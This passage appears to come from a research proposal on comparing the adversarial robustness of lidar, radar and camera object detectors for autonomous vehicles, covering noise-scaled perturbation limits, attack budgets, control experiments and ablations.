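Perturbation limits should be multiples of each sensor's measurement noise. If the standard deviation of the range error is 2 cm for a lidar and 10 cm for a radar, the 10 cm limit common in lidar studies is five standard deviations for the lidar and one for the radar. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the lidar detector SECOND kept 99 per cent of its mAP when points moved by 1 cm, 93 per cent at 3 cm and 73 per cent at 10 cm. A lidar detector might therefore look robust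 or fragile depending on the multiple chosen, so researchers should test a range of multiples and find the one at which half the cars go undetected.

Even with the same limit on each value, the total perturbation allowed differs between sensors because they produce different numbers of values. A colour image of 1,600 by 900 pixels contains 4.3 million values, and changing each by one standard deviation gives a noise-scaled L2 size of about 2,080. For 200 radar detections with four values each, the size is 28. The experiment should therefore be run twice, once with the same limit on each value and once with the same total size. If radar looked safer in the first run but not in the second, the difference would be due to its smaller number of values.

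Each detector needs an attack suited to its input, with gradients that pass through any voxelization or thresholding. A gradient-free search would serve as a check, because the white-box attack is too weak if the search ever beats it. Random noise of the same size would be a second control. To test transfer, the attacker should use a substitute network trained on different recordings.

Three further versions would test the arguments about sparsity, velocity and resolution separately. One would thin the lidar scans until each car had as many points as in the radar data, another would remove velocity from the radar detections, and the third would blur the lidar positions to the radar's resolution. Each would require retraining the detector before attacking it, since a network not trained on sparse or blurred data will fail on it even without an attack.
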